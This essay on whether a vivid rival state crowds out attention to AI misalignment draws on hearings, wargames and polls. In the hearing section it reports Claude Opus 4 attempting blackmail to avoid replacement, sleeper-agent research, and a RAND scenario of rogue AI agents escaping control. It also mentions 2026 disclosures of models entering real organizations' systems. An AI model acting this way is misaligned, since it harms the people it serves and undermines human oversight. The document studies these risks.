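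When the Soviet Union intervened in African conflicts in 1978, President Carter's National Security Adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, came to see the interventions as part of a plan for expansion, while his Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, considered them opportunistic. Carter wavered until Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He then said that the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his time in office. Yarhi-Milo attributes this partly to a sense of personal betrayal, because Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier and come home believing they understood each other. Vance considered the invasion an aberration. The intelligence agencies based their estimates on the growing Soviet arsenal, which none of the three men used to explain his own view.

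Vivid experience of a rival can also make it look less dangerous. Ronald Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits between 1985 and 1988, came to call him a friend, and repeatedly cited his impressions from these meetings as a reason to believe that Soviet aims had changed. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, who had much less contact with Soviet leaders, never changed his mind.

Besides friendship, two events in 1988 did a lot to persuade Reagan. Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections. Yarhi-Milo therefore finds moderate support for the theory that leaders judge an adversary by its costly actions. She does not ask whether any of the leaders judged their adversary correctly.

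Her cases all concern information about a human adversary, so they can't show whether leaders neglect a danger that has no leader to meet. But they suggest two ways officials could misjudge AI. Agencies with decades of practice counting missiles may turn to counting the rival's chips and data centers, because they have no comparable way to measure misalignment. Officials may also form a personal impression of the AI. If they talk to a courteous, helpful system every day, that could reassure them more than a technical report worries them, even though a misaligned system could be just as courteous.

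### Biases that favor hawks

Kahneman and Renshon (2009) argue in *Hawkish Biases* that almost all the biases psychologists have recently discovered favor hawkish choices in a conflict, meaning choices that lean toward suspicion, hostility and aggression. A leader who gets conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove will find the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be.

The seven biases they list do not include availability or vividness, so their claim could be true even if officials found an AI takeover as easy to picture as an enemy attack. At least three of the seven could affect the choice about the AI.

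People tend to attribute what others do to their character and overlook their circumstances. In one experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when they knew the writer had not chosen which side to argue, they thought the essay reflected the writer's real opinion. Officials might similarly see a rival's AI program as proof of aggression when the rival is only reacting to the officials' own program.

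People also overestimate their control over events. Researchers gave participants a button and told them to make a particular color appear on a screen. The participants believed they had substantial control, although a computer determined the result. Stress makes people prefer strategies that feel controllable, even if they lead to worse outcomes. A government under attack might therefore overestimate its ability to switch the AI off.

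People who expect to lose tend to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Kahneman and Renshon use this tendency to explain why countries prolong wars they should settle. It could also lead a losing state to gamble on a doubtful AI system.

But hawkish biases don't always favor accepting the AI. In a war game that Kahneman and Renshon describe, players were generally too optimistic. Those who attacked without provocation were especially overconfident, though this effect was statistically significant only for men. An overconfident state, like the angry one in the earlier example, might refuse the AI.

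Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that their evidence comes from experiments that did not involve conflict, and that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision. They also accept that suspicion is sometimes right. For example, more European politicians in the 1930s should have attributed Hitler's actions to his character instead of excusing them as a reaction to the Treaty of Versailles.

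Critics had already challenged the claim when the two first made it in a 2007 magazine article. Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007) reports a reply by the journalist Matthew Continetti, who argued that doves show the same biases just as often. Doves take an adversary's docility at face value, as hawks do with hostility. Someone who is a hawk about the rival and a dove about the AI can make both mistakes at once.

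### The hearing of June 25, 2025

On June 25, 2025, members of the US House of Representatives discussed AI for 100 minutes with both dangers in front of them. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, shows the chairman, John Moolenaar, opening by asking whether free nations or authoritarian regimes will lead the future of AI.

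One witness, Mark Beall, had helped launch the Pentagon's AI center and now handled government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told the U.S. House committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was a familiar competition for economic and military advantage, and the second was a race toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which humans might lose control of. In his written statement, Beall said the second race was harder to grasp "because it's unprecedented" and got less attention for this reason.

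That is close to the hypothesis, and Beall has experience inside the Pentagon. But he offered no measurements, and part of his job was to win attention for the issue. He was also more cautious in person, leaving out the word "unprecedented" and saying only that the difficulty was "probably" why the second race got less attention. He also dropped a suggestion that the country might need a treaty and a line saying that nobody could win the superintelligence race, only survive it. He may have been short of time or thought that this audience would rather hear about winning.

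Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, made both dangers vivid. He showed a photograph of the head of Huawei, a Chinese technology company, beside President Xi Jinping. He then showed news footage of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun and asked his colleagues to imagine it firing at an American soldier. Next he played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines that has escaped human control. He said the machines were a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention.

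His next sentence moved from the film, whose machines belong to no country, to a warning about China. He said China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us at every turn". It is hard to tell whether he meant China or AGI would do this.

But Krishnamoorthi went on to say that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, until they know it is safe, and announced that he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. So he had not forgotten about misalignment. He seems to have used the rival to make the AI danger feel urgent, and then supported a remedy for both.

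Later in the hearing, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went from evidence about an American system to a worry about Chinese ones. He described a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model learned from emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some scenarios, it tried to blackmail him. Clark said that models from every major AI lab behaved similarly when tested. He then said that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

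Representative Neal Dunn asked whether he should worry that his own computer could turn on him. Clark told him not to, because American companies research this behavior and publish their findings, and suggested looking closely for it in Chinese models. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could act one way for six months and then change. Clark replied that Anthropic's own research had shown that developers could build such "sleeper agents", and that one of its teams would need about a month to test a model for them. Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better.

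Dunn had asked about his own computer, but Clark's answer was mostly about someone else's. Clark had a reason for turning to China, since outsiders are less likely to hear about a fault in a Chinese model, but publishing a fault does not repair it.

Fourteen members asked questions that morning, and eleven named China or its ruling party. Four asked about AI systems that turn on people or escape their control, and all four also named China. The most direct question came from Representative Jill Tokuda, who asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an AI system that the whole world would then have to deal with. She had run out of time by then, so she requested written answers.

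Representative Nathaniel Moran asked what red line the United States could not allow China to cross. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AI system can build its own successors, regardless of the country. Moran agreed and concluded that the United States had to win the race.

Only Representative Dusty Johnson asked directly whether caution could make the United States lose its lead, saying that safety and speed seemed to conflict. Clark disagreed, comparing safe AI to cars with airbags, which sell better. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank, said that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. But Mahnken also worried that Chinese leaders might trust AI too much and start a war they could not win. Representative Zach Nunn answered that Americans needed to be just as realistic about their own AI. Mahnken had easily seen the danger of relying on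 a doubtful system when China was relying on it.

The witnesses also disagreed about talking to China. Beall favored a narrow dialogue if uncontrollable systems seemed close, and Representative Seth Moulton wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Mahnken thought the United States and China were very far from any such agreement because nobody knew how the technology would develop.

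### A cyberattack with no known culprit

Unlike the committee, participants in exercises set up by RAND, an American research organization, had to make decisions in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour scenario called "Robot Insurgency", in which players took the roles of the president's most senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

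In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knew their motives.

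The first issue in RAND's list of what players wanted to know is who did it, and whether China was involved. This could look like a fixation on the rival, but the question was reasonable. RAND had withheld the culprit in the first turn, and the scenario had the government considering military action against suspected states as well as shutdowns to contain AI agents. The answer also mattered a great deal, because the players favored very different responses to each suspect:

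| Culprit | Favored response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the AI from spreading | Necessary partner |

Players said that confronting China and cooperating with it were mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking for its close help against a rogue AI.

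When officials can choose only one of two responses, a modest error in estimating who is responsible can reverse the decision. Suppose the only suspects are China and a rogue AI, and the right response to either causes no loss. Confronting China when the AI is responsible causes a loss of 200, because the AI spreads in the meantime and a war may start. Cooperating with China when China is responsible causes a loss of 100. If *p* is the probability that China is responsible, the expected loss is 200(1 − *p*) from confronting and 100*p* from cooperating. Confronting is better only if *p* is above two-thirds.

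If the true probability of a Chinese attack is 50%, confronting has an expected loss of 100 and cooperating one of 50. But advisers who can easily picture an attack might put the probability at 70%. Confronting then seems to have an expected loss of 60, against 70 for cooperating, so they choose confronting, even though its true expected loss is twice that of cooperating. These numbers are invented, and different losses would change the probability at which confronting becomes the better option.

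Players also looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure defenses and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. Such measures give a government time to find the culprit before it has to choose.

In the second turn, the players shifted their attention to the AI. All four groups wanted ways to attack it, and all four said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to China, set up by both governments before any such crisis. They still asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the situation. They also wanted a psychological analysis of the AI's motives, much as they might for a foreign leader.

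This counts against the idea that a human rival always gets more attention than misaligned AI. However, the players changed course after being told for certain that an AI was responsible, whereas the state in the opening example has only its engineers' suspicions. Smith and colleagues also don't report how likely players thought each culprit was, so we can't tell from their account whether players suspected China too much in the first turn.

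### Deciding whether to deploy

When RAND's scenario begins, it is already too late to keep the AI out of the world's computers. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, players can still decide whether to deploy a risky system. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

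Players usually form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each team can take only two policy actions per turn, so dealing with one problem means neglecting another. By the end, one or more teams may be able to deploy an AI system that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll helps determine whether the system is safe.

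No team delayed this final deployment over safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Companies told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority themselves. Governments sometimes took strong action on safety early in the game and then moved on to other goals. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying first.

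Some players were more careful at earlier stages. Pausing development before the most advanced systems existed often prevented a catastrophe, and in almost every game at least one team argued for safety. Players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States, which most speakers at the House hearing would not have predicted.

Competition explains the final deployments better than ignorance of the danger or a failure of imagination, because a team that waits may lose to one that doesn't. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and many players already knew about the risks. They could probably picture an AI catastrophe quite well, and they deployed anyway. The players therefore made the choices the hypothesis predicts, but for a different reason.

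A game also leaves out much of what makes the danger serious. Nobody dies from a bad dice roll, and players who have spent hours building a powerful AI may want to see what happens.

The evidence has other weaknesses, many of which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they compared notes along the way. They relied partly on memory, since they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Most groups came from universities, training courses, think tanks and companies, so the results may not apply to serving officials.

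### Other reasons to focus on China

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party exists to examine strategic competition between the United States and China, so its members are expected to bring up China at any hearing. This alone could explain why eleven of the fourteen questioners named China, so the count doesn't show how much attention individual members give each danger. Researchers could learn more by comparing these questions with what the same members ask about AI on committees with a different remit.

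A committee's remit can also preserve an older bias. If legislators set up a committee for whichever danger is easiest to picture, it will keep holding hearings on that danger even after another has become more serious. The bias would lie in the legislators' choice of which danger to give a committee, since each hearing would be reasonable given the committee's purpose.

Commercial interests may have played a part as well. Clark asked for stricter controls on chip exports to China, faster adoption of AI by the government and 50 gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. Talk of a race supports all three requests, and the last two would help Anthropic find customers and electricity. But Clark also asked for more government testing of AI models, citing the blackmail experiment on his own company's product. Lobbyists may have influenced members before the hearing in ways the transcript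 can't show, but they did not keep misalignment off the agenda.

Some speakers may have mentioned China because they wanted action on AI safety. When Moran asked about AI systems that do AI research, Clark said nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. The country had to work on such problems, he added, "or else, you will lose the race". A speaker who expects the audience to care mainly about China has good reason to present safety as a way to beat it. Counting references to China would then exaggerate how much the speaker worries about it. The tactic could still backfire if the audience remembers only the race.

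It was also easier for members to do something about China, so a legislator with five minutes to speak might reasonably have chosen to focus on it. Members had bills to track exported chips, stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI models and block China's access to restricted chips through cloud services. They had fewer options for dealing with loss of control. When Representative Ro Khanna asked whether the law should require outside checks on high-risk AI, Clark said it was too early, because experts first had to design the tests and agree on them.

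The evidence about China was stronger too. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had brought 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in the previous year. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. By contrast, Clark emphasized that the blackmail had happened in an extreme experiment and that nobody had yet seen such behavior in the real world. An unbiased committee might well have spent more time on the danger with better evidence.

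That changed in 2026, when several American companies disclosed that their models had entered the systems of real organizations. If legislators had focused on China mainly because of the evidence, they should since have asked more questions about misalignment, particularly in American models. If an enemy holds their attention better, they should mostly have asked whether a Chinese model could do the same to American organizations. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing transcripts of hearings from before and after the disclosures, as long as the committees had the same remit.

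## What does the public choose when beating a rival conflicts with AI safety?

If a visible rival makes people neglect the risk from AI, we would expect them to choose beating the rival over keeping AI safe. American voters have usually chosen safety when pollsters offered them a similar choice. Americans also say that they worry a great deal about China, and both sets of answers can be sincere. But the polls test the hypothesis less directly than their headlines suggest, because none of them compares military defeat with losing control of an AI system.

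### Safety or speed

Opponents of strict AI rules in the United States often argue that such rules would let China take the lead. Between April 3 and 7, 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but more of them favored regulation than opposed it. A majority also chose stricter rules when the company asked 2,299 voters a similar question in March 2025.

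The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. For one question, respondents read that some leaders wanted to help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials worried about releasing the most advanced models without review. Asked where the government should focus, 69% chose safety review and 19% chose helping companies develop AI quickly.

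The result was closer in Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), from March 9 and 10. It asked which was the bigger risk: letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, or imposing strict regulations that "might allow countries like China" to become the world leader. Of those surveyed, 43% said limited regulation, 33% said strict regulation, and 23% were not sure. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to call limited regulation the bigger risk (48% to 42%).

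Only one of these pollsters measured how mentioning the rival changes people's answers. In an undated survey, America's New Majority Project asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or allow it. It then raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and asked again. Support for allowing rapid development rose from 19% to 33%, and support for limits fell from 66% to 50%.

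The table also includes a Gallup survey described in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Neither of the survey's two options mentioned a rival.

| Poll | Where the rival came up | Chose safety or limits | Chose speed or the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | In neither option | 80% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute | In the introduction | 69% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | Not yet raised | 66% | 19% |
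| America's New Majority Project, second answer | Just before the question | 50% | 33% |
| Swartz | In the choice itself | Over 50% | Under 50% |
| Napolitan News Service | In the choice itself | 43% | 33% |

Safety tends to have a smaller lead in questions that make the rival more prominent. Most of these questions differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence, but America's New Majority Project asked the same question twice, and the lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17. Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the drop came from thinking about China. Some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the pollsters wanted, and others may have kept theirs to look consistent. Still, the rival appears to reduce support for limits considerably, though not enough to reverse the majority.

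### What the voters were choosing between

These voters were risking a lead in technology, which is far less serious than the defeat facing the state in the opening example. Suppose falling behind counts as a loss of 20 instead of 100, with everything else unchanged. Refusing the AI then has an expected loss of 0.40 × 20 = 8. Accepting it has an expected loss of 0.10 × 20 = 2 from the rival and 50 from AI takeover. Someone who gives takeover an attention weight of *a* sees a loss of 2 + 50*a* from accepting, so refusing looks better whenever *a* is above 0.12, compared with 0.6 in the original example. A voter could therefore ignore most of the AI danger and still choose safety in a poll, then choose the AI if the enemy were about to win a war.

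The safety option also covered much more than misalignment. In its question about safety review, the AI Policy Institute listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure as example risks. A voter who read that list might well have pictured a human enemy using AI and chosen safety review as a defense against the rival. Voters who want "stricter rules" may be thinking about jobs or children, the themes that moved people most in the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues.

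Another of the institute's questions dealt more directly with misalignment but did not mention a rival. It asked voters to choose between no regulation and required safeguards, including measures to stop AI from evading human control, and they chose the safeguards by 78% to 8%.

When the institute asked voters which goal mattered more in AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Voters thus ranked both safety and strategic advantage above freedom for AI companies, but these results don't show how they would rank safety against strategic advantage.

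Many of them may see no conflict between the two. In the same poll, 64% supported restrictions on sharing AI with China, Russia and other adversaries. Change Research also found in March 2025 that most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, but most preferred stricter rules at home when they had to choose.

### Worry about China

When surveys cover only the rival, Americans can seem to care about little else. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at 6 or more, and 38% rated it 10.

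People who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership in AI, but they were no more or less concerned about China leading. RAND infers that concern about China leading comes from broader views about China. The hypothesis predicts this, because people can dread a familiar enemy having AI without knowing anything about the technology. The concern may also be sensible, since someone who distrusts a government can want to keep a weapon out of its hands without knowing how the weapon works.

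RAND asked how concerned people *would be* if China took the lead. Respondents had to assume that China was already ahead, so their answers measure how much they would mind that, not how likely they think it is. A similar difference may explain an apparent contradiction between two of the earlier polls. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, a plurality of 43% said that the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to safety than rapid development in the United States. Voters in the Napolitan poll leaned the other way, but they were judging regulations that only "might" let China lead. A person could consistently give both answers if they thought that Chinese leadership would be terrible but that American regulation was unlikely to cause it.

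A later survey found less enthusiasm for leading. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from June 22 to 28, 2026. Of these, 43% said it was extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. In the detailed results (Pew Research Center, 2026), 22% chose "extremely important", whereas 37% of RAND's respondents had rated the importance of American leadership 10 out of 10. Opinion may have changed in the year between the surveys, but the scales also differ, and there is no way to tell which score out of 10 matches "very important".

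Only 12% thought the United States was more advanced than China in AI, while 36% thought China was ahead, so the low figure did not come from confidence in an American lead.

Concern about both dangers seems to rise with age. In the Pew survey, leadership was extremely or very important to 26% of adults under 30 and 56% of those aged 65 or over. The AI Policy Institute's own survey, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. If worry about a rival displaced worry about AI, the older group should have been less concerned about AI. But these are averages from separate polls, so the older people who worry about China may not be the ones who worry about AI.

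### One danger or two

A question about a single danger measures concern, and people can be very concerned about several dangers at once. The AI Policy Institute found that 84% of voters agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI systems and that Congress should address it. That is higher than RAND's 72% for China, but it doesn't show that loss of control worries Americans more. Agreeing with a prewritten statement is easier than rating one's own concern, and this statement combined a claim about the risk with a proposal that few people would object to.

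A headline from March 2026 could lead readers to make a similar mistake. In *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, published by the news outlet Semafor, Jones (2026) describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations. More people supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than believed that America must lead China in technology. But people could support all of these, so these levels of support don't show which they would choose in a conflict. Suppose 80% agree with guardrails and 70% agree with beating China. At least 50% must then agree with both. If all of those people would give up guardrails when forced to choose, beating China would win with at least 70%, despite being the less popular statement.

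A forced choice avoids this problem but creates another for testing the hypothesis. Crowding out means that people don't think of the AI danger while they are thinking about the rival, but a question that describes both dangers brings the AI danger to mind. In the worked example, this would raise the attention weight before anyone answers. The polls are therefore good evidence against the idea that people dismiss AI risks even when someone points them out, but they show little about what people notice on their own.

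Research on joint and separate evaluation suggests that comparing options can change people's preferences as well as what they notice. In the 1990s, Hsee, who also worked on the kiss and shock experiments, asked people to price secondhand dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one that looked new, while people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so the number had little influence until people had another to compare it with.

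The rival's hostility may work like the torn cover in the dictionary experiment, since people can see that it is bad without comparing it to anything. A 5% chance of losing control of an AI system is more like the number of entries, which few people know how to judge on its own. If so, a choice that presents both dangers should help people take the probability into account, whereas a meeting about the rival alone would not. This is an inference from the experiment, which did not involve danger.

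The AI Policy Institute's results show that support for a ban can depend heavily on the alternative. When the alternative was data centers without AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted to ban new data centers in their community, but only 38% did when the alternative was data centers with AI guardrails. Voters could consistently switch this way if they prefer regulated data centers to a ban, and a ban to unregulated data centers. But reporting either result alone would be misleading about how many people want a ban.

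How much people think about AI risk in everyday life is harder to measure. Few voters in Jain's survey made AI a top issue, but concern about the economy or health care could explain that as easily as concern about China. Pollsters could measure this attention better by asking what might go wrong if the government used powerful AI against an enemy, and counting how many people mentioned losing control of the AI unprompted.

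### Who paid and how they asked

Several of these polls came from organizations with an interest in the answer. The Human Artistry Campaign's members include musicians and actors whose work AI threatens. In the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network used a January poll by the institute, which he called "our polling", to call for legislation. Beall was the witness who told the House committee that the race toward superintelligence received too little attention.

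Sponsorship does not easily explain why safety comes out ahead, because a survey with a sponsor concerned with competition found the same result. That survey, which Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, recorded the widest margin for safety in the table, although the project works to keep the United States technologically competitive. The project could have publicized only the finding from another survey by the same partners, reported by Gallup, that 87% of Americans think foreign governments are at least somewhat likely to attack the country with AI within 20 years.

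Wording has more influence on the size of the majority. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. It also asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, which it compared to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety. Before voters answered, it summarized the case for cooperation, including bioweapons and loss of human control, and the case against, including the risk that China might carry on without restrictions. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed and the rest unsure, which is 68% support among voters who gave an opinion. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters in May and found that 51% favored coordinating with other countries on AI regulation, while 49% preferred that the United States act independently. The parties were six points apart in the institute's poll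 but about 20 points apart in the Fox poll.

### An experiment from 2018

A better test of the rival's influence would vary only what people read about the rival. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this in a survey they published in 2019, and the experiment is described in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, according to the Center's *Executive summary*.

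Everyone first read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. A control group read nothing more, and each of the other three groups read one message:

- The nationalist message argued that the United States must invest to stay ahead of China, and quoted a leaked government memo.
- The race-risks message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not fully understand or control. It quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war.
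- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization but could also do good.

Participants then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the arms race. They also said whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it meant giving up some American advantages. The table combines the "strongly" and "somewhat" answers from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

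| Message | Agreed with military investment | Disagreed with military investment | Agreed with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| Race risks | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

The report says that the race-risks message reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%", but the share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points. The 27% seems to describe a fall in the average score on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). If we count each "I don't know" as the overall average, the score falls from about 0.61 to 0.45, which matches the published figure. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or by less than 5%.

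Even this modest effect could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three messages on two statements. The common-humanity message contained the same warning about uncontrollable military AI but had no such effect. If the effect was real, the quotation about a world war may have mattered more than the warning. People would then have turned against military AI because they pictured a war between human enemies rather than a loss of control over a machine.

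The nationalist message did not increase support for military AI, which is evidence against the idea that emphasizing a rival easily makes people want to race. But the control group had also just read about an arms race with China, so the experiment shows only that adding more about the rival made little difference. It did not include a group that had read nothing about China.

Participants did not treat investment and cooperation as opposites. The correlation between their answers to the two statements was only −0.05. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* shows a correlation of −0.12, still weak, among those who read the race-risks message.

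In the same survey, the public's ranking of the dangers varied with how the researchers described them. On average, people put the chance of conflict between major countries at 60% and the chance of "harmful consequences of AI" at 45%. But when the researchers described AI systems that might unintentionally act against their users' values, people put the chance that this would affect large numbers of Americans within ten years at 60%, the same figure they gave for a US-China AI arms race. The concrete description may have made misalignment easier to imagine, but the questions also differed in other ways.

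### Opinion outside the United States

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed people pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and combined the features at random to isolate the effect of each one. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preference was about as strong for AI in warfare as for AI in workplaces and policing.

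A question about war did not make people favor faster development, although it might be expected to bring an enemy to mind. But the proposals offered "innovation" rather than victory, so the result doesn't show what people would accept to avoid losing.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Chinese citizens may care less about the trade-off, or the study may have been too small to detect a weak preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on economic growth. The Jamestown Foundation found that 80% of students in China expected AI to do more good than harm, but 31% wanted the government to regulate it and only 6% actively opposed regulation. Neither survey had Chinese respondents choose between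 safe AI and beating the United States.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs favored safety less strongly than everyone else. Senior officials usually belong to this group, so a government may be less cautious than polls of the general public suggest.

The strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from a survey about military AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) questioned 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, in January 2026. The survey described six military uses of AI, from decision support to weapons that kill without human control. People with hawkish views on foreign policy were more supportive of these uses, as were Europeans who distrusted Russia. People who saw AI as risky were also more supportive, the opposite of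 what Jungherr and colleagues had expected.

The survey results suggest that some people may see risky military AI as a strategic necessity. They might think that AI is dangerous but that facing an enemy without it would be worse, as a state does when it accepts a system it doubts. But respondents may also have been thinking of the risk from AI in an enemy's hands, in which case their support for their own country's military AI would be a response to the rival and have little to do with misalignment. Their acceptance had limits, since weapons that kill without human control had the least support in all nine countries.

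## When is it a mistake to give the rival more weight?

A state may be right to accept an AI system that might be misaligned in order to hold off a rival. The rival may be the more likely danger, and people may have good reasons to mind conquest more than an accident that does the same damage. Anyone who calls the choice biased has to show that the extra weight on the rival comes from something that neither evidence nor values can justify, such as people having seen photographs of one danger but not the other.

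### Better evidence about the rival

Analysts can judge a hostile state by the treaties it has kept or broken, what its leaders have said they want, and satellite photographs of its bases. They have no such record for an AI takeover, and expert estimates of AI catastrophe run from almost 0% to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from well-known AI researchers, including Yann LeCun (below 0.01%), Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%), Paul Christiano (46%) and Roman Yampolskiy (99.9%). Definitions explain part of the gap, since some people count only human extinction and others also count a permanent loss of human power.

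Larger groups also disagree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares a 2023 survey of AI researchers with the audience of an event at Harvard. Both groups answered nearly the same question, but the researchers' average estimate was 16.2% and the audience's was 50.5%. This is probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend such an event.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts disagreed with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Their estimates for AI alone were also far apart. But the gap can shrink or even reverse when the question is about a smaller disaster, as it did in a 2026 survey described in the Forecasting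 Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| Harvard audience | Nearly the same | 40–60% |
| Experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 | AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% |
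| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 70% |

The wording of a question can also change the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an example from a survey about when AI will match human workers. Asking about "full automation of labor" instead of machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical person changed the median answer by more than 69 years. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the wording of the 2023 survey encouraged answers about extinction.

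Officials therefore have a fair reason to trust their figures for the rival more than any figure for AI. But low trust in an estimate is not a reason to treat the danger as zero. Suppose the state in the opening example thinks the chance of takeover is equally likely to be 0% or 10%. The expected loss is then half of 0 plus half of 100, or 50, the same as if the chance were known to be 5%.

The disagreement does matter when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for the decision. In the opening example, accepting the AI is better if the chance of takeover is below 3%. A state using the superforecasters' 2% would accept the system, and one using the experts' 12% would refuse it. Those forecasts cover the whole world until 2100, so neither properly estimates the risk from a single system, but two unbiased governments could disagree in the same way.

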